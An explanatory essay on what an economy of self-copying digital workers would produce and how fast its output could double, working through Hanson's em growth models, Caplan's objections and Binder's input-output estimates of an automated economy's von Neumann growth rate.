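# What self-copying digital workers would produce, for whom, and how fast their output could double

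## The question and the concepts it needs

A digital mind is software that can do a person's mental work and that its owner can copy like any other file. If digital minds could take over most jobs, the workforce could grow as fast as factories build computers and robots, and some economists conclude that total output would then double every few years, every year or even every month. It now doubles in a little over two decades. Critics doubt that growth would be this fast. People arguing about speed also tend to skip the simpler question of what this output would consist of and who would want it.

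In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a world where software copies of human brains, which he calls ems, do nearly all the work. For most of the book, he assumes that this world's economy doubles every month. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book on the blog Econlib, called the growth forecast its "single craziest claim". In June 2016, a reader named Bill Woolsey put the question well in a comment on the review: "What are the EM's producing (doubling each month) and why?"

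Woolsey guessed at three kinds of output. Ems might make goods and services for biological humans, who in Hanson's picture have retired and live on their investments. They might make computers and power plants to run more ems, who would direct robots to build still more of both. Or they might make games, novels, art and music for ems to enjoy, though Woolsey wondered how much another doubling of these works would be worth to anyone. Hanson replied two days later that most of the output would be whatever ems need to subsist. The discussion below takes Woolsey's options in turn and adds a fourth, that nobody values the output at all.

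### Digital minds and ems

"Em" is short for "brain emulation". An older term is "upload". In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told Horgan that making an em means porting the software in one particular human brain to new computer hardware. A good em would have its original's memories, skills and habits, and could do the same job.

An em is one kind of digital mind. An AI system trained from scratch, rather than modeled on a particular brain, would be another if it could do the same work. Much of the recent writing on growth is about trained AI, but the difference is small for the economics because both kinds of worker are files that can be copied.

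Other papers define digital minds differently. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines them as computer systems capable of subjective experience; the 67 experts in its survey gave such systems a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) also uses the term for conscious machines. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses traits that an observer can check, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and leaves consciousness open. The definition here also leaves consciousness open, but it is based on the ability to work. A virtual friend with a consistent character but limited intelligence could count for Shiller, but it counts here only if it can do somebody's job. Whether a digital mind feels anything doesn't affect how many servers it can help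 to build, though it may matter a great deal to whether output that only digital minds enjoy is worth having.

### Why copying matters

It takes about thirty years from birth to produce a surgeon, and when she retires, her hospital has to replace her with someone who took just as long. Hanson says an em can be trained once to do a job and then copied a million times. Each copy's upkeep is the hardware, energy, cooling and space it needs to run, and it also needs robots for physical work. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, lists what it takes to make more computers (raw materials, design, manufacturing and energy) and argues that digital workers with robots could in principle supply all of it. If so, digital workers could increase their own numbers by building more computers to run copies on.

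Human populations once did something similar. In *The Duplicator*, a thought experiment about a machine that copies people, Karnofsky points out that for most of history more output meant more children, who grew up to produce more output. With the demographic transition, richer societies began to have fewer children, and extra output made people richer without increasing the population.

Standard growth theory describes the world after that change. Output depends on capital (machines, buildings, computers), labour and technology. Savers can use part of each year's output to add to capital, but not to labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in their literature review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that whichever of capital and labour is scarcer then limits output, however much of the other accumulates.

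A small production function, which is just a formula that turns inputs into output, shows how. Take a common textbook form:

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here Y is output, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. The exponents mean that 1% more machines raises output by about a third of a per cent, and 1% more workers raises it by about two thirds of a per cent. An economy with 100 machines and 100 workers produces 100 units a year. We now add machines, first with the workforce fixed at 100 and then with a new worker for every new machine.

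| Machines | Output with 100 workers | Output with one worker per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 126 | 200 |
| 400 | 159 | 400 |
| 800 | 200 | 800 |

With a fixed workforce, it takes eight times the machines to get twice the output. The first hundred extra machines add about a quarter of a unit each. The last four hundred add only about a tenth of a unit each, because the same hundred people have more and more equipment to run, and much of it stands idle. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. In the right-hand column the returns do not diminish, because there are always enough workers to run every machine.

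Wear and tear makes the contrast starker. Suppose that a tenth of all machines break down each year and that one unit of output buys one new machine. Even if the hundred workers consumed nothing and reinvested everything they made, the stock would stop growing at about 3,160 machines, because replacing broken machines would then take the whole output of 316 units. Output would be a little over three times its original level and would stay there until someone invented better technology. Trammell and Korinek note that rich countries have relied on technology that makes labour more productive, and that this technology has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

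Now suppose one unit of output buys either a machine or a digital worker, and a tenth of each wears out every year. The economy starts with 200 machines and workers in total, so replacing those that wear out takes 20 units in the first year. If the economy reinvests all 100 units of its output, the other 80 add to the stock of machines and workers, which grows by 40%. The stock keeps growing by 40% a year because the ratio of output to stock stays the same. Output therefore doubles in about two years, even without new ideas.

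The numbers are made up, and the formula favors fast growth because it leaves out land, ore and anything else in fixed supply, and assumes that digital workers can do every task. Much of the disagreement about speed is over these simplifications. But the mechanism doesn't depend on these numbers, and it fits how people behave now. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, observes that extra factories would be little use today because nobody could staff them. So people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of what they reinvest replaces worn-out capital.

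### What a doubling time means

The doubling time in years is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous yearly growth rate. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth a year and in under three years at 30%. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Writers on the subject usually put the threshold for "explosive growth" at about 30%, ten times today's rate.

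Monthly doubling is far more extreme than yearly doubling. An economy that doubled every month would multiply its output by 4,096 in one year, which would take about 280 years at 3% annual growth. After two years, its output would be nearly 17 million times the original, compared with four times for an economy that doubled yearly. Evidence for yearly doubling therefore gives very little support to monthly doubling.

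### Where output goes

The UN's System of National Accounts, the international standard for figures such as gross domestic product (GDP), divides everything a country produces into final consumption, capital formation and exports. The world as a whole has nobody to export to, so all its output goes to the first two. Final consumption is output that people use directly to meet the needs and wants of households and the community. Capital formation, or investment, is output that adds to the stock of machines, buildings and computers or replaces what has worn out.

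Firms also sell things to one another that never reach a final buyer, such as the steel in a car. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calls these intermediate inputs. They do not count separately in GDP, because the price of the car already includes the price of the steel.

An imaginary island has three firms, all owned by its few hundred human residents. A power company generates electricity worth 30. It sells 10 of this to a factory that makes servers and 20 to a studio where digital minds make films. The factory sells its servers for 50, all to the studio, which uses them to house more digital minds. The studio sells its films for 70, all to the residents. Total sales come to 150, which the BEA would call gross output. GDP leaves out the 30 of electricity because it is an intermediate input. That makes GDP 120, of which 50 is investment (the servers) and 70 is final consumption (the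 films).

Suppose that next year the residents tire of films and have the studio's digital minds design and build servers instead. The servers sell for the same 70. GDP is still 120, so the total doesn't show that final consumption has fallen to zero.

### How fast, and for whom

How fast output can double is a question about production. It depends on how long machines and digital workers take to make more of themselves, and on what gets in the way. The island example shows that the same total output can serve very different users. But speed can't be settled without considering use, because what the output is used for helps determine how fast it can grow.

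The most direct link is reinvestment. The economy that starts with 100 machines and 100 digital workers grows by 40% a year if its owners reinvest everything. If they keep half the output, replacements still take 20 units, only 30 go to expansion, and growth falls to 15%, a doubling every five years. If they consume four-fifths, as people do now, the remaining 20 units just cover replacements and the economy does not grow. Binder finds a milder version of this effect in US industrial data. A fully automated economy would double in roughly a year if it reinvested everything and in 20 months if it reinvested half. In both cases, the economy doubles fastest when its owners consume almost nothing. For comparison, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an earlier post by Binder, puts US private investment at about 18% of GDP, with about 13% of GDP going to physical capital.

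Growth also depends on demand. Shulman and Bostrom expect hardware to multiply quickly for as long as its output can pay for its manufacture, which depends partly on whether there are buyers. Shiller thinks demand will be the limit. He expects there to be enough computing power for most purposes, but thinks people's interest, comfort and felt need will limit the number of digital minds. He suggests hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. A tenfold rise over that period would mean a doubling every five or six years, which is fast for a population but much slower than Hanson's doubling time of a month.

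Binder is less worried about demand. He says that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and he expects rival countries and companies to reinvest most of what they make in any case. The argument about reinvestment seems stronger, because an economy that doubled every year would reach ten times today's output in under four years, compared with decades at 3% a year. After that, its growth would depend on new wants or on rivalry.

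The doubling time also depends on which output is measured, since the number of machines could grow explosively while what people consume might not. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines can build machines unaided but consumer goods still need some human labour. If consumer goods follow a formula like the one above, with an exponent of a third on capital, a machine stock that grows by 30% a year raises consumption by only about 10% a year. If human labour is harder to replace than the formula allows, consumption can grow no faster than technology raises the productivity of that labour.

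Readers of Caplan's posts raised the same difficulty, with examples in which GDP growth could look too high or too low. Under his follow-up on Econlib (2016), one suggested that if AIs buying poetry from each other counts as production, GDP could easily triple every day. Under the original review, Topher Hallquist took up Woolsey's point and imagined the year 2116 with GDP per biological human about eight times today's, measured against the price of food. That is an ordinary growth rate of a little over 2% a year. But in his example a robot butler costs about as much as a washing machine, and personal assistants are practically free. He asked whether such a world had grown eightfold or had done something much more dramatic.

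## The case that copyable workers would make output double within months or years

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) estimates how fast output would grow with copyable workers. It changes one assumption in a standard growth model, letting machines both help people do their jobs and do those jobs themselves. Output in the model then doubles every 18 months. The one-month doubling time in his later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), comes from other, weaker arguments.

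### The 2001 model

Output in the model is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents work as in the earlier formula. Labour is the sum L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to replace them. While computers are expensive, nobody builds U, and ordinary computers make human workers more valuable. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build U as well.

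Hanson assumes that investors demand a constant interest rate when the economy grows steadily. It follows that other capital grows exactly as fast as output. The value of all computers also keeps pace with output, so their number grows faster than output, by the rate at which they get cheaper. Putting this into the production function and solving for the growth rate of output, g, gives

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

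Here a is the growth rate of general technology, h is the growth rate of the human population and p is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. The denominator is less than 1 because more output buys more capital, which produces more output.

When machines can do human jobs, investors can buy workers the way they buy computers. The human population then drops out of the numerator, and labour's exponent α is added to the computers' exponent γ.

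Hanson's example uses values that he calls conservative. He sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. The population grows by 1.5% a year, technology by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 0.347. Before machine intelligence, growth is

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.0207 / 0.48 = 4.3% a year

and afterwards it is

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.104 / 0.23 = 45% a year.

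The time output takes to double falls from 16 years to 18 months. The number of machine workers grows even faster, by about 80% a year, while their wages fall as fast as computer prices.

Some jobs might stay human because customers want to be served by a person, perhaps for the status it brings. If these jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months. When Hanson instead raises all three exponents by a fifth, and lowers technology growth to keep the starting rate about the same, output doubles in less than six months. The doubling time is evidently sensitive to small changes in the exponents.

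### Where the speed comes from

Most of the speed depends on computer prices. Suppose they stop falling on the day machines become able to do human jobs. The formula then gives 0.01 / 0.23, or about 4.3% a year, which happens to be the rate Hanson started with. Working out all four combinations shows what each change contributes:

| | People do the jobs | Machines can do the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Computer prices constant | 2.9% a year | 4.3% a year |
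| Computer prices halve every two years | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |

Copying alone raises the growth rate by about half, and so do falling computer prices alone. Together they multiply it by about fifteen, because cheaper computers then make workers cheaper. With copying, the price decline acts on an input with an exponent of 0.27 instead of 0.02.

Hanson's result depends heavily on the price trend lasting, which he simply assumes. A somewhat slower trend would not weaken the case much. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite a halving time of about two and a half years for computer hardware. At that pace, Hanson's formula gives growth of 37% a year, which doubles output in a little under two years.

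Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives a similar breakdown in words. He guessed that producing workers as quickly as the economy needs them could double or quadruple growth rates. The rest of the acceleration would come from the falling cost of computing, and from faster innovation in computers once most workers ran on them.

Copying alone adds little to growth in the 2001 model because Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together. His three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every worker, machine and computer raises output by only 71%. That isn't enough output to double the inputs again at the same pace. Each doubling therefore takes longer than the last, and growth slows toward zero unless technology keeps improving or computer prices keep falling.

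If the exponents added up to 1, there would be constant returns to scale: doubling all the inputs would double output, and the extra output would supply the inputs for the next doubling. This is why the simple economy of machines and digital workers described earlier could grow by 40% a year without new ideas. The denominator of Hanson's formula is zero in this case, so if technology also improved, growth would speed up year after year instead of settling at a steady rate. Hanson chose diminishing returns to rule this out, though he noted that growth theorists often prefer constant or increasing returns.

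The usual argument for constant returns, that a second copy of every factory, machine and worker should produce as much as the first, fails for things that nobody can copy, such as land and ore. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources at under 5%. In their version of the model, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by that share. With a share of 5% and technology growing by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year and doubles every three and a half years, even if computers never get cheaper. Hanson's exponents leave 23% for inputs that nobody can add to, which looks too high, so his model probably understates what copying can do and relies too heavily on the price of computers. Growth would be slower if resources became a bottleneck and their share of income rose.

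The model also overstates the speed of growth because it assumes that machines never wear out and that new factories start work as soon as they are paid for. Ignoring construction time hardly matters at 4% annual growth, but at 45% the economy would more than double in the two years a factory might take to build.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology and computers improve with experience, so that faster growth brings faster progress. He chose the new parameters to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. The model is of little use for forecasting a specific doubling time because the result changes so much when machines take over just one hundredth of production, but it does suggest that Hanson's main model leaves out a strong source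 of acceleration.

### From eighteen months to one month

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson derives a doubling time of one month in two ways, both of which Caplan quotes in his Econlib review. None of the 2001 calculations gives that figure.

The first estimate starts with 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took equally long, or in five weeks if it took ten times as long. Hanson concludes that today's manufacturing could reproduce itself within a few weeks to a few months.

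But the parts that a printer can't print include its motors and electronics, which come from factories that no printer can print either. The tenfold allowance for them is a guess. How fast a whole economy can double depends on how long all its factories, mines and power stations together take to make another set of themselves, and we can learn very little about that from how fast a printer makes its own plastic parts.

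Hanson's second argument is from history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) treats estimates of world output over two million years as a sequence of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. In his preferred fit, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming. Under industry, the doubling time is approaching 6.3 years. The move to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the move to industry is making it about 140 times faster again. If another era arrives with a similar speedup, output will double every week or two.

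He also fitted a second curve to the same data. It needs an extra era, with a doubling time of 58 years, between farming and modern industry, and Hanson found this era hard to interpret. The two curves fit about equally well but lead to very different forecasts:

| Curve | Average error | Doubling time of industry | Possible doubling times of the next era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three eras with gradual transitions | 1.7% | 6.3 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
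| Four eras added together | 1.8% | 15 years | about 3 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years |

Hanson makes a simpler version of the argument in the magazine article. He writes that past transitions sped up growth by a factor of between 60 and 250, and that output now doubles in about 15 years, so after another transition it would double in somewhere between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His range requires starting from the 6.3-year doubling time in his preferred fit, a pace the world economy has never reached. Starting from today's doubling time of about 23 years gives five weeks to four and a half months.

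The data are also thin. Hanson had 54 data points for two million years, and only two, both population estimates, cover the time before 10,000 BC. For most of history, the output figures are calculated from population. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* had written a statistical paper on long-run growth but still thought the data were so bad that fancy mathematics might add nothing to a verbal debate.

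The method has also not been good at predicting dates. The 2001 paper cites a projection from historical trends that the economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. World growth is still about 3% a year. In the magazine, Hanson counted doublings per era and concluded that the next transition was either overdue or due around 2075. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he used a different theory, based on the supply of savings, and expected the change in about a century and a half.

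In the abstract of another version of the growth-eras paper, Hanson says the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era of very fast growth. In *The Age of Em*, he calls it a weak clue that deserves attention because there are so few others. That seems fair, but a weak clue isn't enough to favor a doubling time of one month over six months or two years.

### Caplan's objection and Hanson's reply

Caplan's main objection is that the evidence is too weak. He argues that almost all fantastic claims are false, so a claim as fantastic as monthly doubling should start with a probability near zero, and two flimsy arguments can't raise it far. In a second post on Econlib, he called one in a million a generous probability for monthly doubling, even if ems arrive. To get from there to even odds, Hanson would need evidence a million times more likely if he is right than if he is wrong. Two curves that fit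 equally well but give next doubling times differing by a factor of more than a hundred fall far short of that.

Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that one could have used the same reasoning to rule out farming and industry. Obstacles delayed both until people overcame them. He expects the same to happen again, especially if the first city or nation to clear the obstacles could quickly dominate the world. He thinks Caplan's near-zero prior comes from intuition, and suspects Caplan would have given equally low odds to manned flight in 1850 or space flight in 1900.

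Caplan pointed out that manned flight existed in 1850 (balloons had been carrying passengers for decades). More seriously, he said that predicting a technology is very different from predicting that it will quickly transform society. He also thought Hanson had misjudged the obstacles, because an economy that doubles every month has to overcome a new and larger set each month. And he accused Hanson of mechanically applying growth theory to a situation it was never designed for.

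Hanson's historical reply works against anyone who thinks growth can't jump, but it does little to support monthly doubling, because the two past jumps are compatible with doubling times anywhere from weeks to years. Caplan, however, rejected far more than monthly doubling. He wrote that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate, to about 6% a year. In *Caplan Debate Status*, a later summary of their disagreements, Hanson writes that Caplan seems to accept that standard models predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers, and that growth rates have twice jumped more than fiftyfold. Yet by Hanson's account, Caplan still can't see growth even doubling, because of bottlenecks.

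It is hard to defend a low prior for a claim as modest as 6% growth. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argues that growth has sped up greatly over history, and that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase. China has already grown much faster than 6%, with Erdil and Besiroglu citing sustained growth of around 10% a year and a peak of around 15%. China was catching up with richer countries and could copy their factories and methods, but an economy of digital workers would also largely copy existing factories at first, and it wouldn't have to wait for people to grow up and move to the cities.

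### Growth that accelerates

Hanson's main model assumes that technology improves at the same pace whatever happens to the workforce. Trammell and Korinek ask what changes when machines take over production, research or both.

In the simplest model of production, machines are perfect substitutes for workers, and a single number describes how many new machines one machine can build in a year. If that number stays fixed, output grows at a steady rate, probably a very high one by today's standards. If technology keeps improving the machines, the number rises and growth accelerates. For example, the machines might double in number in the first year and triple in the second. With a fixed supply of land, growth becomes steady again, at the 20% a year calculated above.

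Automating research alone could do much less. If AI does all the research but production still needs people, better technology raises output, which pays for more research computers, which improve technology again. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by about a third of a per cent. A 1% improvement therefore leads to a further third of a per cent, then a ninth, and so on, for a total of 1.5%. Long-run growth rises by half and then stays steady.

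If each 1% of extra research yielded more than 1% of extra productivity, each round of gains would be larger than the last, and growth would accelerate. This seems to happen in some fields. The same kind of estimate gives a productivity gain of about 5% for semiconductors, if the industry has not benefited from advances made elsewhere, and more than 1% for AI software. Even where returns are lower, there could be a temporary burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, which is about the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has been doubling every ten months. But some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and more researchers won't shorten the wait.

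Growth accelerates much more easily when machines do both production and research. Better technology then raises output, and the extra output can be spent on more machines, which raise output further. In Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis, growth accelerates if two numbers add up to more than 1: the combined exponent on all the inputs that output can buy, and the percentage gain in productivity from 1% more research. With Bloom's estimate of 0.32 for research, the combined exponent only has to be above 0.68. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so growth would accelerate if the digital workers also did the research, even with the diminishing returns he built in to keep growth steady.

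In the model, this kind of growth reaches infinite output in a finite time, so the model must fail at some point. We can't tell from the model whether that happens when output doubles every two years, every two months or every two weeks. The theory therefore allows for a one-month doubling time at some stage but doesn't show that it is likely.

### The odds of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed three arguments for explosive growth, using the usual threshold of 30% a year, and nine against it.

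Their first argument is the acceleration just described. The second needs no new technology, only cheap digital workers. Using American figures for capital and labour and assuming constant returns, they calculate that output grows by more than 30% a year if adding a digital worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the saving rate. At the hardware prices they use, and with their preferred estimate of the computing power of a human brain, a digital worker costs about $15,000. The economy then has to save at least 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate. If a brain's work takes ten times as much computing, a worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything. Cheaper hardware would solve that problem in time.

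However, this estimate leaves out the cost of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot. If every digital worker needed one, the required saving rate would be about 83%. Many jobs don't need a robot, and mass production should make robots cheaper, but explosive growth still depends on the cost of robots as well as the cost of digital workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu raise another difficulty themselves. When a human population doubles, the numbers of workers and consumers both double, so output can double while consumption per person stays the same. If digital workers don't count as consumers, all the extra output has to go to the same number of humans, and it may be harder to keep finding things worth making for them. Like Binder, they think there is plenty of room for consumption to grow at first, because most people live far below the standard of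 their country's richest residents. They add that closing this gap would need no new technology.

The third argument is that automation could cause a single large jump in output, even if growth later returned to normal. Suppose humans still did a tenth of all tasks, and the tasks were fairly poor substitutes for one another. Output could still rise a hundredfold if digital labour for the other tasks were practically unlimited. Whether that counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. A hundredfold rise within 17 years requires growth of more than 30% a year, while the same rise over 40 years requires about 12%.

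The nine objections include regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, unreliable AI and a preference for human service. Erdil and Besiroglu judge five of them unlikely to block explosive growth and the other four very unlikely. On regulation, they point to England, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers got workers and machines out anyway, and England had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

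Erdil and Besiroglu still put the overall chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, assuming that AI able to do most or all human work arrives. Even unlikely obstacles can add up to such odds. Nine independent obstacles, each with a 7% chance of stopping explosive growth, would together stop it about half the time. Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles are related, which lowers the combined risk. But they also concede something close to Caplan's point, that the forecast stretches growth models beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. They consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low, and report Davidson's estimate as 30%.

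### Shulman's case for months

The researcher Carl Shulman expects growth much faster than the 30% threshold. The summary of his interview with Rob Wiblin, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, suggests that a machine economy might copy all its components every few months. It adds that this could be a conservative estimate, because some complex organisms reproduce in days.

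Shulman's underlying argument is that duplicating digital workers and their machines should increase output, even if none of the workers is smarter than a capable human. Japan similarly has a much larger economy than Singapore because it has many times as many people doing the same kinds of work with the same kinds of equipment.

Shulman told Wiblin that decades of progress in computing had not already accelerated growth because computers could do only a small part of the economy's work. Increasing the amount of arithmetic a billionfold raises its value by much less than a billionfold, because everything it has to be combined with stays scarce. He estimates that each doubling of computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. He expects that to approach a full doubling as AI becomes able to replace people across all tasks.

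He also responds to Caplan's point about zoning. Rich countries might refuse to permit the new factories, but a place such as the United Arab Emirates could allow them and multiply its income a hundredfold, which would put pressure on other countries to follow. This argument requires only one willing government with enough land and energy, so it addresses local building rules better than shortages of equipment.

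The comparison with biology is less convincing as a guide to speed. Fast-reproducing organisms show that complex things can physically copy themselves in days, but they use materials and processes quite unlike those in a chip factory, and a digital workforce would have to start with existing factories. Davidson and Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion*, tentatively estimate that robots with abundant AI labour but current physical technology could double in number in about a year, "rather than a month or a decade". Binder's calculation from industrial data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* also gives about a year. To reach a doubling time of months, the digital workers would first have to invent much faster ways of making things.

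## How fast an automated economy could physically reproduce itself

Binder's estimate of about a year comes from a calculation covering every US industry, including the motor and electronics factories that Hanson guessed about in the 3D-printer argument.

### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. It uses tables that list what each industry buys from every other. An entry might give the electricity that goes into a dollar's worth of aluminum, or the aluminum that goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

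The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. In the long run all its industries have to grow at the same rate, because any industry that fell behind would leave the others short of what it supplies. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest rate that all of them can sustain together.

A hypothetical economy makes only machines and steel, and has no human workers or consumers. A machine in a workshop builds 2 new machines a year, and a machine in a steelworks makes 4 tonnes of steel a year. Each new machine contains 8 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

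One workshop machine needs 16 tonnes of steel a year, the output of 4 steelworks machines. So an economy with 100 machines should put 20 in workshops and 80 in steelworks. The steelworks then make 320 tonnes, exactly enough for the workshops to build 40 machines. Ten of these replace worn-out machines and 30 add to the stock. The von Neumann growth rate is therefore 0.3 a year, and output doubles every 0.69 / 0.3 = 2.3 years.

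Any other split gives slower growth. With 50 machines in each place, the steelworks make only 200 tonnes, enough for 25 new machines, so three quarters of the workshop machines stand idle. After replacements, the stock grows by only 15%.

With hundreds of products, the same bookkeeping becomes a matrix equation:

(I − A − D) v = g B v

Here v lists the yearly output of every industry and g is the growth rate. A contains the inputs that each unit of output uses up, B the stock of equipment and buildings it needs, and D the part of that stock that wears out each year. I is the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged. The left side is the output remaining after replacing used-up inputs and worn-out stock, and the right side is the new equipment and buildings needed to grow at rate g.

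In the example, v is 40 machines and 320 tonnes of steel. For machines, the equation is 40 − 10 = g × 100, so g is 0.3. For steel, it is 320 − 8 × 40 = 0, since the economy uses all its steel and keeps no stock. Solving the equation gives both the growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

### Binder's growth rates

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this equation to 398 US industries, using the government's tables for 2017, the most recent available. Binder adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power stations to the $27 trillion of equipment and buildings that private firms own. He assumes 2017 technology, except that machines do all the work people did.

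He also leaves out foreign trade and assumes that households consume nothing. His rates therefore describe an economy that puts everything it makes into its own expansion, and they are not evidence about whether anyone would want to run one.

Binder first treats labour as free and finds that the economy can grow at 0.61 a year if factories use their equipment as much as they do now. He then adds the cost of the robots and computers that would replace people. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000. It would work around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, so it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Every worker also needs computing, and a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, would provide enough for about 130 workers.

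These costs lower the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56, because the workers are cheap compared with the factories they work in. Binder then allows for more expensive mining and energy, and finally for the time needed to build and install things. The rates below are continuously compounded.

| Growth rate per year | Current use of plant | Full production | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
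| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers priced in | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy costs added | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags added | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time after all costs | 18 months | 15 months | 14 months | 9 months |

"Full production" means no machine stands idle during existing shifts. "Emergency" means running day and night, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. The last column allows no stops. Binder expects robot factories to run somewhere between the emergency level and nonstop operation.

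The cost of computing is the least certain of these inputs. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, and plant is used as much as it is now, growth falls to 0.33 a year and output doubles in just over two years. A tenfold increase doesn't cover the whole range. In a comment posted as djbinder, Binder accepted that computing a thousand times as expensive could slow growth a lot, but he expects the slowdown to be short because costs will keep falling.

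The results don't depend much on which country is used. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 rich countries. Apart from Britain and Ireland, where the data are faulty, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54.

Construction delays, which Hanson's model ignored, lower these rates. If each new machine in the two-product economy takes a year to install, growth falls from 30% a year to about 22%. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. A builder doesn't need all the materials on the first day, so the average delay is about half the construction time, and six months allows for factories that take a year to build. This seems reasonable, since most factories now take one to two years but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Even if the average delay for buildings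 were two years, growth in the emergency case would be 0.49 a year, provided that equipment arrived immediately and mining costs stayed the same.

### What the fastest-growing economy makes

The solution to the equation includes the mix of industries, which looks very different from today's economy.

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
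| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centers | – | 0.5% |

Machinery's share of gross output, measured at current prices, is 16 times what it is today. Binder warns against taking such shares literally, because prices would change greatly as the economy shifted toward heavy industry.

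Industries that sell only to households shrink to almost nothing because Binder has removed households' purchases. Some purchases for human workers remain as a side effect of how the tables classify spending. The tables count a mining company's staff lunches and office rent as inputs to mining, so the fully automated mine in the model still pays for both.

### Ore, oil and electricity

Doubling the stock of machines and buildings in a year or two would mean mining roughly as much copper in that time as in all of history, because almost all the copper ever mined is still in use. Average ore now contains about 0.5% copper. Binder estimates that miners would be working ore of about 0.37% once the economy had doubled and 0.15% once it had grown tenfold. Below about 0.1%, copper sits inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

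Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, growth in the emergency case would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year, because these mines are a small part of the economy. Aluminum, which is abundant in the Earth's crust, can also replace copper in most electrical uses.

Oil and gas matter far more. If extracting them took 20 times as much equipment, growth would fall to 0.23 a year. People have already used about half of all recoverable oil, and Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large by today's methods would use up most of the rest. When a reader pointed out that coal and natural gas can be turned into oil, Binder agreed that there are substitutes and said his claim was only about current methods. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

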